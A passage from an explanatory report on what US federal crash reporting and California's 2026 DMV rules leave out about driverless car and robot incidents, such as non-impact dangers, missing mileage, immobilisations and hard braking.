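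No company that runs robots or robotaxis appears to have published an indicator of this kind, the share of unflagged operation it reviews, the results of tests with planted faults, or a comparison of its software's urgency scores with those of blinded human raters.

### What US crash reports leave out

The main public record of driverless car incidents in the United States comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if the driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They have five days to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report.

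Under the order, a company's duty to report a crash begins when it receives notice from any source, including a news story or an unverified complaint, even if the car didn't detect the crash. The order also covers a car that contributes to a collision between others without touching anything. But only a physical impact counts as a crash, which excludes most of the dangers an operator might have missed.

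| Event | Reportable as a crash? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody | No | No impact |
| Stopped car delays an ambulance | No | No impact |
| Car enters a closed freeway lane and hits nothing | No | No impact |
| Another car bumps a robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, with no injury or tow | No | Damage of $1,000 or less, and the robotaxi struck nothing |
| Robotaxi hits a post and causes $200 of damage | Yes | It struck an object |
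| Sidewalk robot breaks a bus shelter | Probably not | The order covers vehicles made mainly for public roads |

NHTSA can still investigate events that fall outside the order, as it did with the school buses, but it has to hear about them some other way.

The reports also can't be used to calculate crash rates. The Assembly's paper counts 927 crashes reported by driverless vehicle companies in the 12 months before June 2026, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to submit their mileage or fleet size. NHTSA also warns against treating the reports as representative of all crashes, mainly because makers of ordinary cars with driver assistance may never learn of a crash. It says driverless cars usually record enough for timely and detailed reports, so there may be fairly few unreported impacts involving robotaxis, even if there are many other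 unreported dangers.

Until 2025, companies had to file a report even in months when they had nothing new to report, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. They no longer have to, so an outsider can't tell a month without crashes from one in which a company failed to file.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing a TechCrunch report, says that a remote operator had been driving in at least two of Tesla's crashes in Austin. One car went over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. Tesla had reported these crashes, but the public could not see the operator's part in them until the written accounts were released without redactions.

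### California's reports on stopped cars

California has begun to collect some of what the federal order omits. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised on April 28, 2026 require companies to report immobilisations, system failures and total mileage. According to the Assembly's paper, the department had previously learned of immobilised cars only through social media and the news.

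An immobilisation report has to state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or was one of several cars from the same company stuck at once. These details would reveal many dangers that software scoring one car at a time could miss. Outsiders could also use them, along with mileage, to calculate a rate.

The definition is narrow, though. A stop counts only if the car is in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes while its help request waits, then drives on after an operator answers, would not count. Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the San Francisco blackout, but Waymo counted only 64 cars that people had to retrieve or move, so the new rule would have captured at most about 4 percent of those stops.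 The reports would not show how long cars waited for an operator in the other stops.

Companies testing under a permit also have to report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. These reports can reveal near misses, but only when the car braked hard. If it failed to detect a pedestrian and drove past without slowing, there would be no braking to report. The requirement also doesn't apply to cars operating under a deployment permit, which Waymo needs for its commercial service.
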